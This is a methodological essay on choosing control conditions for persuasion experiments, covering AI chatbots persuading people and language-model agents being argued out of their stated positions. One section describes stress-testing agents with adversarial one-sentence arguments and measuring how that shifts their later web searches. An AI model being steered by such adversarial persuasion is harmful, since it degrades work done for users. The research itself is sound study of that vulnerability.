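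Assuming zero change for dropouts is cautious but isn't the worst case, since a believer who quits in anger may be more convinced than before. Even if all 18 dropouts from the debunking group had ended at 100 and all 5 from the placebo group had ended at 0, with each set of dropouts starting at about their group's average, debunking would still have lowered belief by about 9.6 points more than the placebo. Dropout this low can't explain a result of that size, but it could easily explain a difference of one point, and effects on matters that the persuasion wasn't about may well be that small.

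The same check matters more at a follow-up, when more people are missing. In the 2024 trial, 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When Costello and colleagues assumed that these participants had returned to their original level of belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used another method, Lee bounds, which doesn't require guessing the missing answers. Hackenburg and colleagues used it because, in the first two studies, people who talked with an AI dropped out less often than those who talked with a human persuader. The method removes people from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have kept the same share. Doing this once with the highest outcomes and once with the lowest gives a range for the effect on people who would have stayed in either group. The whole range for the AI's advantage over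 humans was above zero. In the debunking trial, the method would remove five or six of the 203 placebo participants.

Lee bounds also assume that the treatment doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others less likely. A debunking conversation may break this assumption, because it might drive away people who dislike contradiction and hold the attention of others who would have found a chat about firefighters dull.

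### Placebos in political persuasion

The control group in *AI out-persuades expert humans* talked with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The other participants discussed a British policy issue with one of several AI models or with a human, who was an ordinary survey worker, a champion debater or a professional canvasser. All conversations took place on the same chat platform and lasted two to ten turns. Nobody learned whether their partner was human.

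How much the placebo matters depends on the claim. The headline result is that AI persuaded people more than humans did, and for that comparison the placebo cancels out:

(AI − placebo) − (human − placebo) = AI − human.

A badly chosen placebo could not have produced the AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters, but it could have distorted the same study's estimates that ordinary survey workers moved opinions by 4.7 points and AI moved them by about 13.9. If talking about a pleasant subject made people a point more agreeable to any policy, both estimates would be a point too low.

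The placebo also matched the AI persuaders better than the human ones. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, so their partners spent much of the conversation waiting. Participants assigned to a human partner also waited longer for the conversation to begin. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this longer initial wait did not change the AI's advantage. Still, the effect of a human persuader relative to the placebo includes any effect of waiting and of talking with a human rather than an AI.

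Any effect of the placebo conversation itself matters most where the measured effect is small. In the study's donation experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI persuader gave 21.3 pence more than the placebo group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6 pence). If the non-political chat had made people even slightly less generous than usual, the canvassers' true effect could be close to zero. The AI's effect is too large to be explained this way. All participants had answered questions about the charity and their willingness to give before the conversation, so the placebo group had at least been reminded of the charity.

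A placebo group can also be too small to be of much use. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with Americans about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement before the conversation, after each of the model's messages, and at the end. Those in the placebo condition gave the same ratings while discussing something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Of the 171 conversations in the main comparison, 32 were about standard propositions, 106 were about a participant's personal decision and 24 took place by voice, which leaves nine for the placebo.

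A placebo group of nine people gives only a rough estimate of how much ratings change without persuasion. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around the group's average is plus or minus 11.5 points. For a group of 203, it would be about 2 points either way. All three persuaded groups still moved significantly more than the placebo group, which is possible because many participants moved a long way. Among the people whose ratings Moore and colleagues traced through the conversation, about half moved by an average of 4 points and the rest by an average of 44. Nine placebo conversations are enough to show that persuasion had some effect, but not to distinguish an effect of 10 points from one of 20.

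A good placebo was particularly important in this study because of how it scored persuasion. GPT-5 argued for the proposition if a participant's first rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise, and movement in the model's direction counted as positive. For people near the midpoint, this rule turns random variation into apparent persuasion, as it does in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. Scoring a placebo group the same way shows the size of this bias, but only if the group has enough participants and its first ratings are similar to those of the treatment group.

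The repeated ratings could also affect the two groups differently. Moore and colleagues point out that asking the same question repeatedly may encourage stable answers. This seems more likely in the placebo group, whose members hear nothing new about social media between ratings and may repeat their number. Their answers would then vary less than those of people who reconsider the question each time, and the placebo would remove too little noise. The researchers also recruited some of the groups in different periods and filled them by quota. Differences between those groups could reflect who was taking part at the time, which a placebo conversation can't correct.

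A trial could also compare a persuasive dialogue with both an unrelated chat and a static fact sheet. Suppose the dialogue lowered belief by 7 points more than the chat and by 6 points more than the sheet. The sheet would then have lowered belief by only 1 point more than the chat. The unrelated chat matches the experience of talking with an AI but provides no relevant information, so the 7-point difference includes the effect of everything the dialogue told people. The sheet provides relevant information without a conversation, and the dialogue's 6-point advantage over it could come from better-chosen facts, the chance to raise objections, or just more time spent on the subject.

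### Matching more than length

In all four trials, the placebo resembled the persuasive conversation in some ways. The table lists these similarities and the differences other than subject.

| Trial | Alike in both groups | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | AI partner, three rounds, participants knew it was an AI | Whether the AI argued against something the participant believed |
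| Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts*, second study | GPT-5.2 as partner, comparable format, similar written introduction | The placebo AI opened with a question, and mostly asked about participants' views instead of disputing them |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat platform, limits on turns, no information about whether the partner was human | The model used, and for human persuaders also the waiting times |
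| Moore and colleagues | Ratings during the conversation, four turns in the standard group | Group size, up to ten turns in the personal group, speech in the audio group, recruitment period for some groups |

Length is the easiest of these features to match, but participants may have to do very different things in two conversations of the same length. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, the AI wrote an average of 1,226 words in each debunking conversation, including many facts that contradicted what the participant had said. When an AI asks about a favourite pet instead, the participant may write more, read less and never have to defend anything.

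Psychotherapy trials often compare a treatment with a placebo therapy that offers attention and sympathy but not the technique being tested. In *Establishing Specificity in Psychotherapy*, Baskin, Tierney and colleagues (2003) examined whether these placebos had the same structure as the real treatments: the number and length of sessions, the therapists' training, and whether patients could talk about their own problems or had to stick to neutral topics. Treatments did much better against placebos with a weaker structure than against placebos that matched them, so part of the apparent benefit of a technique had come from comparing it with weaker placebos.

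By that standard, every placebo conversation on an unrelated topic has a weaker structure than the treatment conversation, because participants can't talk about the belief that the study measures. Evidence suggests that some other differences, such as length, don't matter much. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to keep its replies short, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226. Belief fell by 13.8 points after the shorter version and 10.9 after the longer one, a difference that could be due to chance. The amount of reading therefore doesn't seem to explain why debunking works, and a placebo with longer replies from the AI would probably have given a similar estimate.

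Participants' expectations are harder to match across groups. Someone who has spent ten minutes hearing why their theory is wrong can guess why the researchers are asking about it again, while someone who has been talking about dogs has no reason to think their answer should have changed. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, the final question began with a reminder that participants had now had a chance to converse with the AI, then returned to their earlier statement. Everyone read the same wording, but what was only a change of subject after a chat about dogs could sound like an invitation to reconsider after a debunking conversation.

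Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) showed in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* that an active control group doesn't by itself rule out placebo effects. Their example was research on whether action video games improve attention and vision, in which the control group plays a slower game. They asked people what they would expect from each kind of game, and people expected action games to help with the same tasks on which trained players had improved in published studies. Both groups in such a study play for the same number of hours, but only the action-game group expects to do better on the test.

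Researchers could examine expectations about chatbots in the same way, by showing transcripts of the debunking and placebo conversations to people outside the trial and asking how much each would change a believer's rating. If outsiders expected the same change from both, expectations could not explain the difference between the groups. That result seems very unlikely when the placebo conversation is about cats and dogs. A placebo that people might expect to affect their beliefs, such as a conversation about how to judge evidence, would do better on this test, but it might actually change those beliefs and so no longer be a placebo.

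Researchers can also test whether expectations contribute to the effect by telling participants what to expect. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told one group beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them their theory was false. If participants lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to, this announcement should have made the effect larger. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the announcement and by 10.9 without it. After adjustment for initial ratings, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 6.1 points less reduction with the announcement to 2.5 points more. Expectations are therefore unlikely to have increased the effect by much, although the warning may also have put people on their guard, which could have hidden a smaller increase.

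## Neutral conversation about the same topic

Comparison with a placebo conversation about cats and dogs cannot show whether people changed their views on gun control because of the chatbot's arguments or just because they thought about the issue. When the subject is a language model, words such as "background checks" and "self-defense" in its context could also affect its next answer, whichever side the argument took.

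A neutral conversation on the same topic is meant to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the topic. Both effects remain after subtracting the change that follows a placebo conversation. The neutral conversation includes the topic's effect, so subtracting the change after it should leave only the effect of the arguments.

This baseline also helps test whether carryover depends on the argument. Suppose an agent consults fewer sources on diabetes after reading an argument about online privacy than after reading recipes. If it also consults fewer after reading an even-handed account of privacy law, the argument wasn't needed to produce the effect.

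A chatbot can discuss a topic without taking a side in several ways, which control for different things. It can interview people about gun control without offering any information. This makes them think about the issue, but the reasons they come up with will mostly support what they already believe. If the chatbot presents arguments for both sides, people also learn something new, but the result depends on how strong each side's arguments are. If it describes existing gun laws, the conversation keeps the topic's vocabulary and leaves out most of the arguments, though people may think less about their own position.

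### A control chatbot that agreed with everyone

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used a same-topic control to test whether a chatbot could moderate Americans' views on support for Ukraine. In the first experiment, 811 adults chose one of seven statements, from 1 (the next administration should stop all support) to 7 (it should do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter treated the middle option, keeping support at its current level, as the unpolarized position and excluded people who chose it.

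Participants then had six minutes to talk with GPT-4o, which knew their initial answer. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to persuade them to choose the middle option. It had one list of arguments for people who wanted less support and another for people who wanted more. In the control group, it discussed Ukraine without trying to change anyone's opinion. Afterwards, as a distraction, everyone described their favourite holiday, and then they answered the original question again.

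| Change in answer | Control (418 people) | Depolarization chatbot (393 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the middle | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Further from the middle | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| No change | 83.7% | 62.1% |
| Same distance, opposite side | 0.5% | 0.5% |

After adjustment for demographics, the depolarization chatbot reduced the average distance from the middle by 0.39 points relative to the control. Walter summarizes this as a reduction in polarization of about 20 percentage points. The 0.39 points would be about 20% of the initial distance if participants started two points from the middle on average. Walter also measured polarization as the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative. This gap fell by 15% in the treatment group, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and rose from 1.80 to 1.84 in the control group.

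About a month later, Walter invited the participants to what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different account name, a new layout and extra questions. Roughly 70% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. The disguise makes it unlikely that participants were answering to please the researcher.

Walter chose a same-topic control because a waiting period or an unrelated chat would not have separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about the war. Whether this control separated the two depends on what the chatbot told people. Walter describes the control chatbot as having "a neutral conversation about the topic" in the December 2025 version of the paper, but as one "that confirms participants' existing views" in the September version.

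The instructions in the appendix show that the September description is the accurate one. They describe the model as a neutral facilitator, but its task was to confirm people's views, leave them more confident, support their position with facts, and avoid questions that might raise doubts. Whether someone wanted to end aid to Ukraine or increase it, the model gave them arguments for doing so.

The trial therefore compared persuasion towards the middle with encouragement to stay put. To get the effect relative to a truly neutral conversation, we would have to correct the estimate:

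effect against a neutral control = effect against the confirming control − x,

where x is how much further from the middle the confirming chatbot left people than a neutral one would have. If x is 0.1 points, the effect falls from 0.39 to 0.29.

The control group's answers hardly changed, so the confirming chatbot doesn't seem to have made people much more extreme. But x could still be above zero. Walter excluded people at the middle, so regression to the mean should move later answers towards it, and a neutral conversation might have led some people to reconsider. The confirming chatbot may have counteracted both changes. Still, x could account for the whole effect only if a neutral conversation moderated people as much as the depolarization chatbot did, which seems unlikely.

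The choice of control matters more for some of the secondary results. The treatment group was slightly less certain of its opinions afterward than the control group, but the control chatbot had instructions to make people more certain. Treatment participants also enjoyed the chat less and trusted the chatbot less, which is unsurprising because the control chatbot agreed with everyone.

Presenting both sides wouldn't have been an ideal control here either, because the goal was to bring people to the middle, and hearing good arguments from both sides could have some of the same effect. An interview or a description of current aid might have been closer to neutral.

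Walter's second experiment shows why it is worth controlling for discussion of the topic. It paired people with opposing views on immigration and told one person in each pair to move the other towards the middle, with a bonus for changing their opinion. Walter reports that the targets moved 0.10 points closer to the middle, which wasn't statistically significant. The persuaders moved 0.12 points closer (p = 0.010), although nobody had told their partners to moderate them. The persuaders may have moved because of regression to the mean, because they heard the other side, or because they had to argue for moderation. The first two could have affected the targets just as much, so the persuaders' efforts may not have caused any of the 0.10-point change.

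### Open-ended talk that changed opinions

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested a conversation much closer to neutral in *The AI's Poker Face*. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. For the first group, the model had no assigned stance. For the other two, it was told to maintain either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, if it could defend that position, but it was not told to persuade. A fourth group made a short recording of their own views without talking to an AI.

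The conversations with no assigned stance moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough" relative to the recording group (p = 0.011). The "too far" conversations moved opinions about as much in the other direction.

GPT-4o's own leanings may have caused the shift. Frantzi and colleagues used another language model to analyse the transcripts and found that GPT-4o had introduced new evidence or examples in 73% of the conversations with no assigned stance. In those conversations, participants were hearing material that GPT-4o had selected as well as thinking aloud. But the recordings in the control group were short, so spending ten minutes on feminism could also have contributed. To separate the two, a trial would need a group that spent ten minutes answering questions about feminism without hearing anything new.

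In the same analysis, GPT-4o reinforced the participant's opinion or avoided challenging it in 98% of these conversations. A chatbot can evidently be agreeable and still shift opinions in one direction, so researchers can't judge neutrality by tone.

The choice of baseline even affects which stance looks more persuasive. The table shows the shift in opinion for each assigned stance. Negative numbers mean a move towards "not far enough". Subtracting the −0.37 gives the second column of results.

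| Assigned stance | Compared with recording one's views | Compared with no assigned stance |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | −0.59 |
| Too far | +0.38 | +0.75 |

Compared with the recordings, the "not far enough" stance shifted opinions two and a half times as much as the "too far" stance. Compared with the conversation without an assigned stance, "too far" shifted them slightly more (0.75 versus 0.59), though the difference is small given the uncertainty in the estimates.

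Frantzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was more persuasive when its assigned stance matched its own leaning. The transcripts give this some support. When participants disagreed with the model, it addressed their reasons in 83% of the "not far enough" conversations but only 25% of the "too far" ones. The shifts in opinion are weaker evidence, because they could also occur if GPT-4o were equally persuasive on both sides. If assigning a stance moved opinions by 0.67 points in either direction, and any conversation with GPT-4o about feminism added −0.37, the totals would be −1.04 and +0.30, close to the results the team found.

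The recordings are the better comparison for measuring how a chatbot with a given stance affects its users, while the conversation with no assigned stance is better for measuring what assigning the stance adds.

To tell whether a control conversation was neutral, researchers have to check the transcripts, for instance by counting the arguments for each side. Even a neutral conversation can shift opinions, because thinking about a topic can change people's minds. Researchers use a same-topic control to subtract that effect, so they shouldn't rewrite the control until nobody's opinion moves. The average can also stay nearly the same when the conversation is biased. Walter's control group barely moved, although its chatbot argued for whatever people already believed.

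### Informing without persuading

In the first study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told the AI to inform one group of participants about their conspiracy theory rather than persuade them. Belief fell by 11.6 points in this group, compared with 10.9 after the standard debunking conversation. If the informing group were used as a neutral control, debunking would appear to have no effect, even though in the second study it lowered belief by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did.

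The informing AI still gave people relevant facts and counterarguments. Its first messages contained about as much factual rebuttal as the standard AI's, but far less rapport-building, such as validating the participant or looking for common ground. The informing group is therefore a second treatment, and comparing it with the standard group tests whether the aim of persuading, and the warmth that came with it, add anything to the effect of the facts. They don't seem to add much, but the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 3.7 points less reduction in the informing group to 4.9 points more.

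A group controls only for what its conversation leaves out. The informing group is a reasonable control for persuasive intent, which its instructions removed, but not for argument, because the AI was still arguing. Argument is hard to avoid with conspiracy theories, since an accurate account of the evidence for the moon landing is also an argument that it happened. On aid to Ukraine, accurate information can support either side, so researchers can at least try to balance it.

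The group in which the AI had to persuade without facts is more informative about the effect of the topic itself. Belief in this group fell by 3.8 points. The AI made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups. Participants thought about their theory again, but the AI also told them it was false and usually asked them to consider the people affected by the events. If these comments lowered belief or left it unchanged, returning to the topic can't have lowered it by more than 3.8 points.

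### Removing the topic from a model's context

With language models, researchers can also remove the topic from the text. Geng and colleagues did this to learn why reading long political texts changed models' stances. If the sentences most closely related to gun control change a model's answer about gun control, removing them should prevent the change, and showing the model only those sentences should reproduce it. If the text's general slant is responsible, removing those sentences should make little difference.

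To find these sentences, the team used an embedding model to measure how close in meaning each sentence was to each survey topic. For each topic, they took the 10, 50, 100 or 200 closest sentences and either replaced them with a placeholder or removed everything else. They tested Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on three conservative texts, three progressive texts and ten survey topics. The table gives the percentage of stances that changed after the conservative texts.

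| Sentences selected | Grok 4, masked | Grok 4, only these kept | DeepSeek-V3.1, masked | DeepSeek-V3.1, only these kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full text) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 76.7% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 83.3% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 86.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broader framing of the texts and not from information about the specific topic. Grok 4's results with masking fit this conclusion, but its results with only the 50 sentences closest to the topic don't. Those sentences changed 90.0% of its stances, the same share as the full text, so they were enough to produce the change, though not necessary for it. Any substantial part of a conservative text may carry enough of its slant to have this effect. Any text about politics might also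 have done the same, and the experiment can't rule this out because it included no neutral text.

The samples are also small. Three texts and ten topics give about 30 answers per cell, so one answer changes a rate by 3.3 percentage points. The fall in DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 16.7% to 6.7%, which looks like a sign of context leakage, is a change from five answers to two. On progressive texts, masking 200 sentences raised the rate from 10.0% to 27.8%. Grok 4's rate of 90.0% has a 95% interval of about 74% to 97%, which is probably too narrow because it treats the 30 answers as independent when they cover only ten topics.

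Grok 4's 90.0% is also far above the 27.2% of stances it changed in the main reading experiment. These texts and topics must have been unusually effective at changing its stances, so the results may not apply to other texts and topics.

The masking may have removed too little as well. Texts could be up to 80,000 words long, or about 4,000 sentences of 20 words, so masking 200 sentences would remove only 5% of the longest texts. Closeness in meaning also doesn't always identify the sentences that matter. A passage on the dangers of a powerful state could affect an answer about gun control without mentioning guns. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly captures similarity of meaning, not deeper kinds of relevance.

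A neutral text on the same topics would be a more direct test. Researchers could rewrite each conservative text to be even-handed, keeping the subjects, much of the vocabulary and the number of tokens the same, then ask the survey questions after each version. If Grok 4 changed far fewer stances after the neutral version, the conservative slant would be the likely explanation, but if it changed as many, the slant could not be the main cause. A language model could do the rewriting, but researchers would have to check the neutral versions for leanings like the one GPT-4o may have shown on feminism.

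## Persuasion on an irrelevant topic

An even-handed text about gun control covers the same subject as a persuasive one but doesn't press anyone to change sides. That pressure may have effects whatever the topic. It may make people more likely to agree with the next question, and it may also make them resent the chatbot and answer carelessly. A language model that has just reversed its position may check its later work more often.

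In irrelevant-topic persuasion, researchers change the topic but keep the same persuader, tactics, length and any request for a commitment. In Jeong and colleagues' procedure, a separate model writes one sentence of at most 28 words against the agent's stated position, using an assigned tactic such as an appeal to authority. The agent then says whether it agrees, restates the position in its own words, and names one consideration it would apply if the topic came up again. Researchers need to change only the claim to switch the topic from online privacy to university tenure.

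Comparing persuasion about privacy with persuasion on an irrelevant topic removes the effects of being argued with, of giving in, and of the persuader's style. Any remaining difference comes from the new stance on privacy or from the subject of privacy. A neutral conversation about privacy can help separate these two causes.

### Control or treatment

Suppose an agent has to recommend default privacy settings for a website. Persuasion about tenure can serve as a control for persuasion about online privacy, because only the privacy argument is relevant to the task. If the agent instead has to summarize treatments for diabetes, both arguments are irrelevant. Persuasion on either topic is then a test of carryover rather than a control, and it needs to be compared with a baseline without persuasion.

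Invented results for the diabetes task show what happens when researchers confuse the two uses.

| Earlier conversation | Sources consulted |
|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 10 |
| Persuasion about privacy | 8 |
| Persuasion about tenure | 8 |

Researchers who use the tenure group as their control will subtract 8 from 8 and report no carryover, although both kinds of persuasion made the agent consult two fewer sources than it did after the neutral chat. Comparing only the privacy group with the neutral chat will reveal the carryover, but researchers might then conclude that the agent did less work for its user because it had adopted a stance in favor of personal responsibility. The tenure group makes that explanation unlikely, because persuading the agent of an unrelated stance had the same effect.

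Let g be the general effect of persuasion on any topic and s the additional effect of the particular stance on privacy. If the two effects add up, and the stance on tenure has no specific effect of its own, then

- privacy − tenure = s
- tenure − neutral = g
- privacy − neutral = g + s.

In the example, g is −2 and s is 0. Both count as persuasion carryover, since g is also an effect on something the persuasion was not about. The main weakness of irrelevant-topic persuasion as a control is that it also produces g, so subtracting the control result removes g from the carryover estimate. A study with only the two persuaded groups can show that carryover depends on the stance but can't show that there is no carryover.

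### An argument about music

The control also works only if both groups answer the same outcome question. For a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, Conway (2025) recruited 25 Donald Trump supporters who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. ChatGPT challenged this belief with 15 of them over three rounds. With the other ten, it followed the same structure but questioned their opinion about the best musical genre, sometimes playing devil's advocate for a different one.

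This design is close to irrelevant-topic persuasion, but each group rated only its own topic. The music group's ratings therefore can't show how an argument about something else would have affected belief in election fraud. If everyone had rated both topics, each group could have served as the other's control.

Both groups rated their trust in AI, and the comparison between them is valid. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.20 points after the election argument and by 0.70 after the music argument. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −1.3 to +0.3 points. The election argument may have raised trust by over a point less than the music argument did, or the two may have had the same effect.

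The median change was zero on every measure in both groups, but ten people per group is too few to conclude much from this. Changes in confidence in the election belief had a standard deviation of 14.5 points on a 100-point scale. With that much variation, a study would need about 130 people per group to detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

The two arguments may also have felt very different to participants. Election fraud involves people's morals and politics in a way that musical taste usually doesn't. One participant compared the AI to detectives interrogating a suspect. A control topic should matter to participants about as much as the main one, because people feel less pressure from the same script when they care less about the topic.

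### How far persuasion spreads among people

This control hides more carryover the further persuasion spreads from one belief to others. In the first of their 2024 debunking experiments, Costello and colleagues also measured belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. The table gives the average change in belief on the 0-100 scale, excluding the theory each participant had discussed.

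| Theories | After debunking | After placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.05 | +1.64 | −4.7 |
| Only those the participant believed beforehand | −9.39 | −3.32 | −6.1 |

The second row shows regression to the mean. Belief rose slightly in the placebo group overall, but it fell for the theories that participants had initially rated above the midpoint. About a third of the 9.39-point fall after debunking would probably have happened without it. The remaining difference was still 5.3 points two months later (95% interval 2.3 to 8.4), so a brief mood of agreement alone doesn't explain it.

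If Costello and colleagues had used the debunking of a different conspiracy theory as their control, carryover would have lowered the control group's belief in the theory discussed in the treatment by about 6 points. The 16.8-point effect would then have appeared to be about 11 points.

The reason for the spread is less certain. Participants may have learned to ask for better evidence, or lost confidence in an assumption many theories share, such as that governments routinely hide the truth. They may also have become more willing to give up claims in general after an AI talked them out of one. Persuading participants on an irrelevant topic could test this last possibility. If an argument about university tenure lowered belief in the 15 theories just as much, the spread would not depend on anything the AI had taught people about conspiracies.

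Political opinions seem to spread much less. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) had people read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for libertarian policies on transport, taxation, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each issue. The 7,706 participants came from three samples, including one of political insiders such as congressional staff and journalists.

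People's views on the issue they had read about moved by an average of 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the sample. Their views on the other issues moved by an average of −0.02 to 0.01. Of the 144 estimates for other issues, nine were statistically significant, about seven of which would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Across the pooled samples, the effect on other issues was −1.7% of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from −8% to 6%. The article gives 1.4%, which the *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)* correct.

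These opinion pieces would have made good controls for one another, because each had so little effect on the others' topics that subtracting it would have barely changed the results. This is surprising because the topics were related. All four pieces criticized government waste or interference, and a reader persuaded that the government runs veterans' hospitals badly might also have doubted that it could run railways.

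Two further experiments tested for spread between more closely linked opinions. In the first, Coppock and Green asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half of the participants, the question specified employers with deeply held religious convictions. With these words, agreement was 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale, but answers hardly changed on four related questions, including one about officials with religious objections to same-sex marriage. This is weak evidence against spread, because the added words changed what participants were agreeing to, and participants could have answered differently without changing any opinion.

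The second experiment replicated a study by Trump and White, who used graphs to make the growth of income inequality look larger or smaller. The graphs changed beliefs about inequality. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original study (standard error 0.10) and by 0.07 in the replication (standard error 0.07). Neither result is statistically significant, but a real effect of about 0.1 would be consistent with both.

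Coppock and Green point to one exception, the canvassing study by Broockman and Kalla, in which conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. The conspiracy trial also used conversations, while the experiments that found no spread used short texts, graphs or a change of wording. Conversation could explain the difference, but the debunking conversations also had a larger direct effect, and Coppock and Green expect larger effects to spread further.

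Persuasion can appear to change attitudes on related topics when it has failed on its own. Glaser, Dickel and colleagues (2015), in *Lateral attitude change*, distinguish generalization, where attitudes change towards both the original object and related ones, from displacement, where only the related attitudes change. Linne, Glaser and Bohner (2024), in a paper with the same title, looked for displacement after blatant attempts at influence. They found generalization overall, but the 65 participants who had resisted the influence showed a displacement pattern.

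Noise can produce the same pattern if researchers identify resisters by their recorded answers. For example, if everyone's attitudes towards both objects really move by 5 points, and each recorded change includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31% of people will seem not to have moved on the original object, or to have moved the wrong way. Their recorded attitudes towards the related object will still have moved by 5 points on average, so they will look like a case of displacement.

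Whether displacement is common or not, researchers can't assume that a control conversation had no wider effects just because it failed to persuade anyone.

### Agents that kept their position

Jeong and colleagues used irrelevant-topic persuasion as a treatment and found that it increased agents' web activity relative to a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. Some agents changed their stance and kept the new one, while others didn't. If the new stance caused the extra activity, the increase should appear mainly in the agents that adopted that stance.

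Agents that had an earlier conversation searched more and visited more pages on average than agents that had none, whether or not their stance changed lastingly. In the 491 runs with a lasting change of stance, agents averaged 3.19 searches and 5.28 different pages. In the other 259 runs, they averaged 3.02 searches and 5.18 pages. Agents with no earlier conversation averaged 2.51 searches and 4.62 pages. The difference in searches between the first two groups has a 95% interval of about −0.4 to +0.8, treating runs as independent. Experimental conditions that produced more lasting changes of stance didn't reliably show larger changes in behavior.

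These results suggest that most of the effect is general (g in the notation above) and comes from reading and responding to a persuasive text. If so, a second irrelevant argument would be a poor control for this experiment, because comparing against it would remove most of the effect the team found.

The comparison isn't decisive because agents weren't randomly assigned to be persuaded, and those that give in easily may also search differently for other reasons. The results vary by tactic and topic. In runs with evidence-based arguments, persuaded agents made 5.32 searches and the others made 3.25.

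When the argument was about whether cutting the line at a deli was permissible, the order was reversed. Persuaded agents again averaged 5.32 searches, but agents that kept their position averaged 7.23. These groups had only 47 and 73 runs, and the difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Checking that a topic is irrelevant

Both uses of this design require a topic that has nothing to do with the outcome. To check this, Jeong and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two sentences with lists u and v is

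similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Between the persuasive claims and the task prompts, similarity averaged 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.067. For comparison, the team scored the claims against prompts that were explicitly or implicitly related to them, and the average was 0.110, also with a standard deviation of 0.110.

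The unrelated pairs are clearly less similar on average, but the two sets overlap. If the scores for related pairs are normally distributed, about one in five falls below the average for unrelated pairs. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a given claim is irrelevant to a given task.

A claim and a task can also involve the same value without using the same words. For example, one claim was that individuals must take responsibility for their online privacy, and one task was to research ways of helping a friend quit smoking, including support programs. Both involve whether people should rely on themselves or on outside help, so an agent that had just defended personal responsibility might look less closely at support programs.

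The score also covers only the claim and the task prompt. It leaves out the rest of the agent's context, including the agent's own restatement of the claim and the wording of the stance probes. In the deli experiment, the probe mentioned a pregnant woman with a medical emergency, which could influence a later task about health even though cutting a line has nothing to do with medicine.

Even words with no connection to the task can influence a model. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They gave five language models simple questions, such as which continent Greece is on, and preceded each with a fact of the same kind ("Japan is in Asia"), a fact of a different kind, or a single random word. In all three cases, the models became more likely to produce a word from the added text. Without that text, such words typically had a probability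 between 0.001% and 0.1%, and adding it could multiply this by 10 to 100.

A word can remain this unlikely at any one point and still appear in a longer text. If its probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1% at each of 200 positions, the chance that it appears at least once rises from 0.2% to about 18%. An agent that has read about government mandates might therefore put "government" into a search query about diabetes and find different pages. This would be context leakage, and a similarity score near zero would not rule it out. But Niu and colleagues measured only the next word after very short prompts, so the size of the effect in a long agent session is unknown.

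Niu and colleagues also found that false statements raise the probability of the words they contain more than true statements do: "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". If arguments against a model's stated opinion have a similar effect, a persuasive text may influence the model's later output more than a neutral text of the same length. Persuasion on an irrelevant topic would control for this, because it also contradicts the model. The study tested facts, not opinions, so the extension to opinions remains a conjecture.

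Researchers can more easily distinguish a general effect of persuasion from the influence of particular words if they use several irrelevant topics. If agents search more after arguments about tenure, Mars colonization and social media, no single topic's vocabulary can explain the increase. Researchers can also check the search queries for words that the agent saw only in the argument. They would still need to vary the persuasion tactics, because an argument that appeals to evidence uses words like "studies" and "data" on every topic, and these could prompt an agent to search more whether or not it was persuaded.

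## Persuasion in the opposite direction

Arguments about tenure and online privacy expose an agent to different words, regardless of how they affect its stance. Researchers can reduce this difference by having the persuader argue opposite sides of the same topic. They randomly assign one group to hear that individuals must take responsibility for their online privacy, and the other to hear that governments and technology companies must do more. Both groups then hear from the same persuader for about the same time and think about the same issue.

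### What the subtraction removes

Let G be the effect that any such conversation has on the outcome, whichever side the persuader takes, together with regression to the mean and the effect of being asked twice. Let P be the push from the arguments for a claim and Q the push from the arguments against it. If higher numbers mean more agreement with the claim, then

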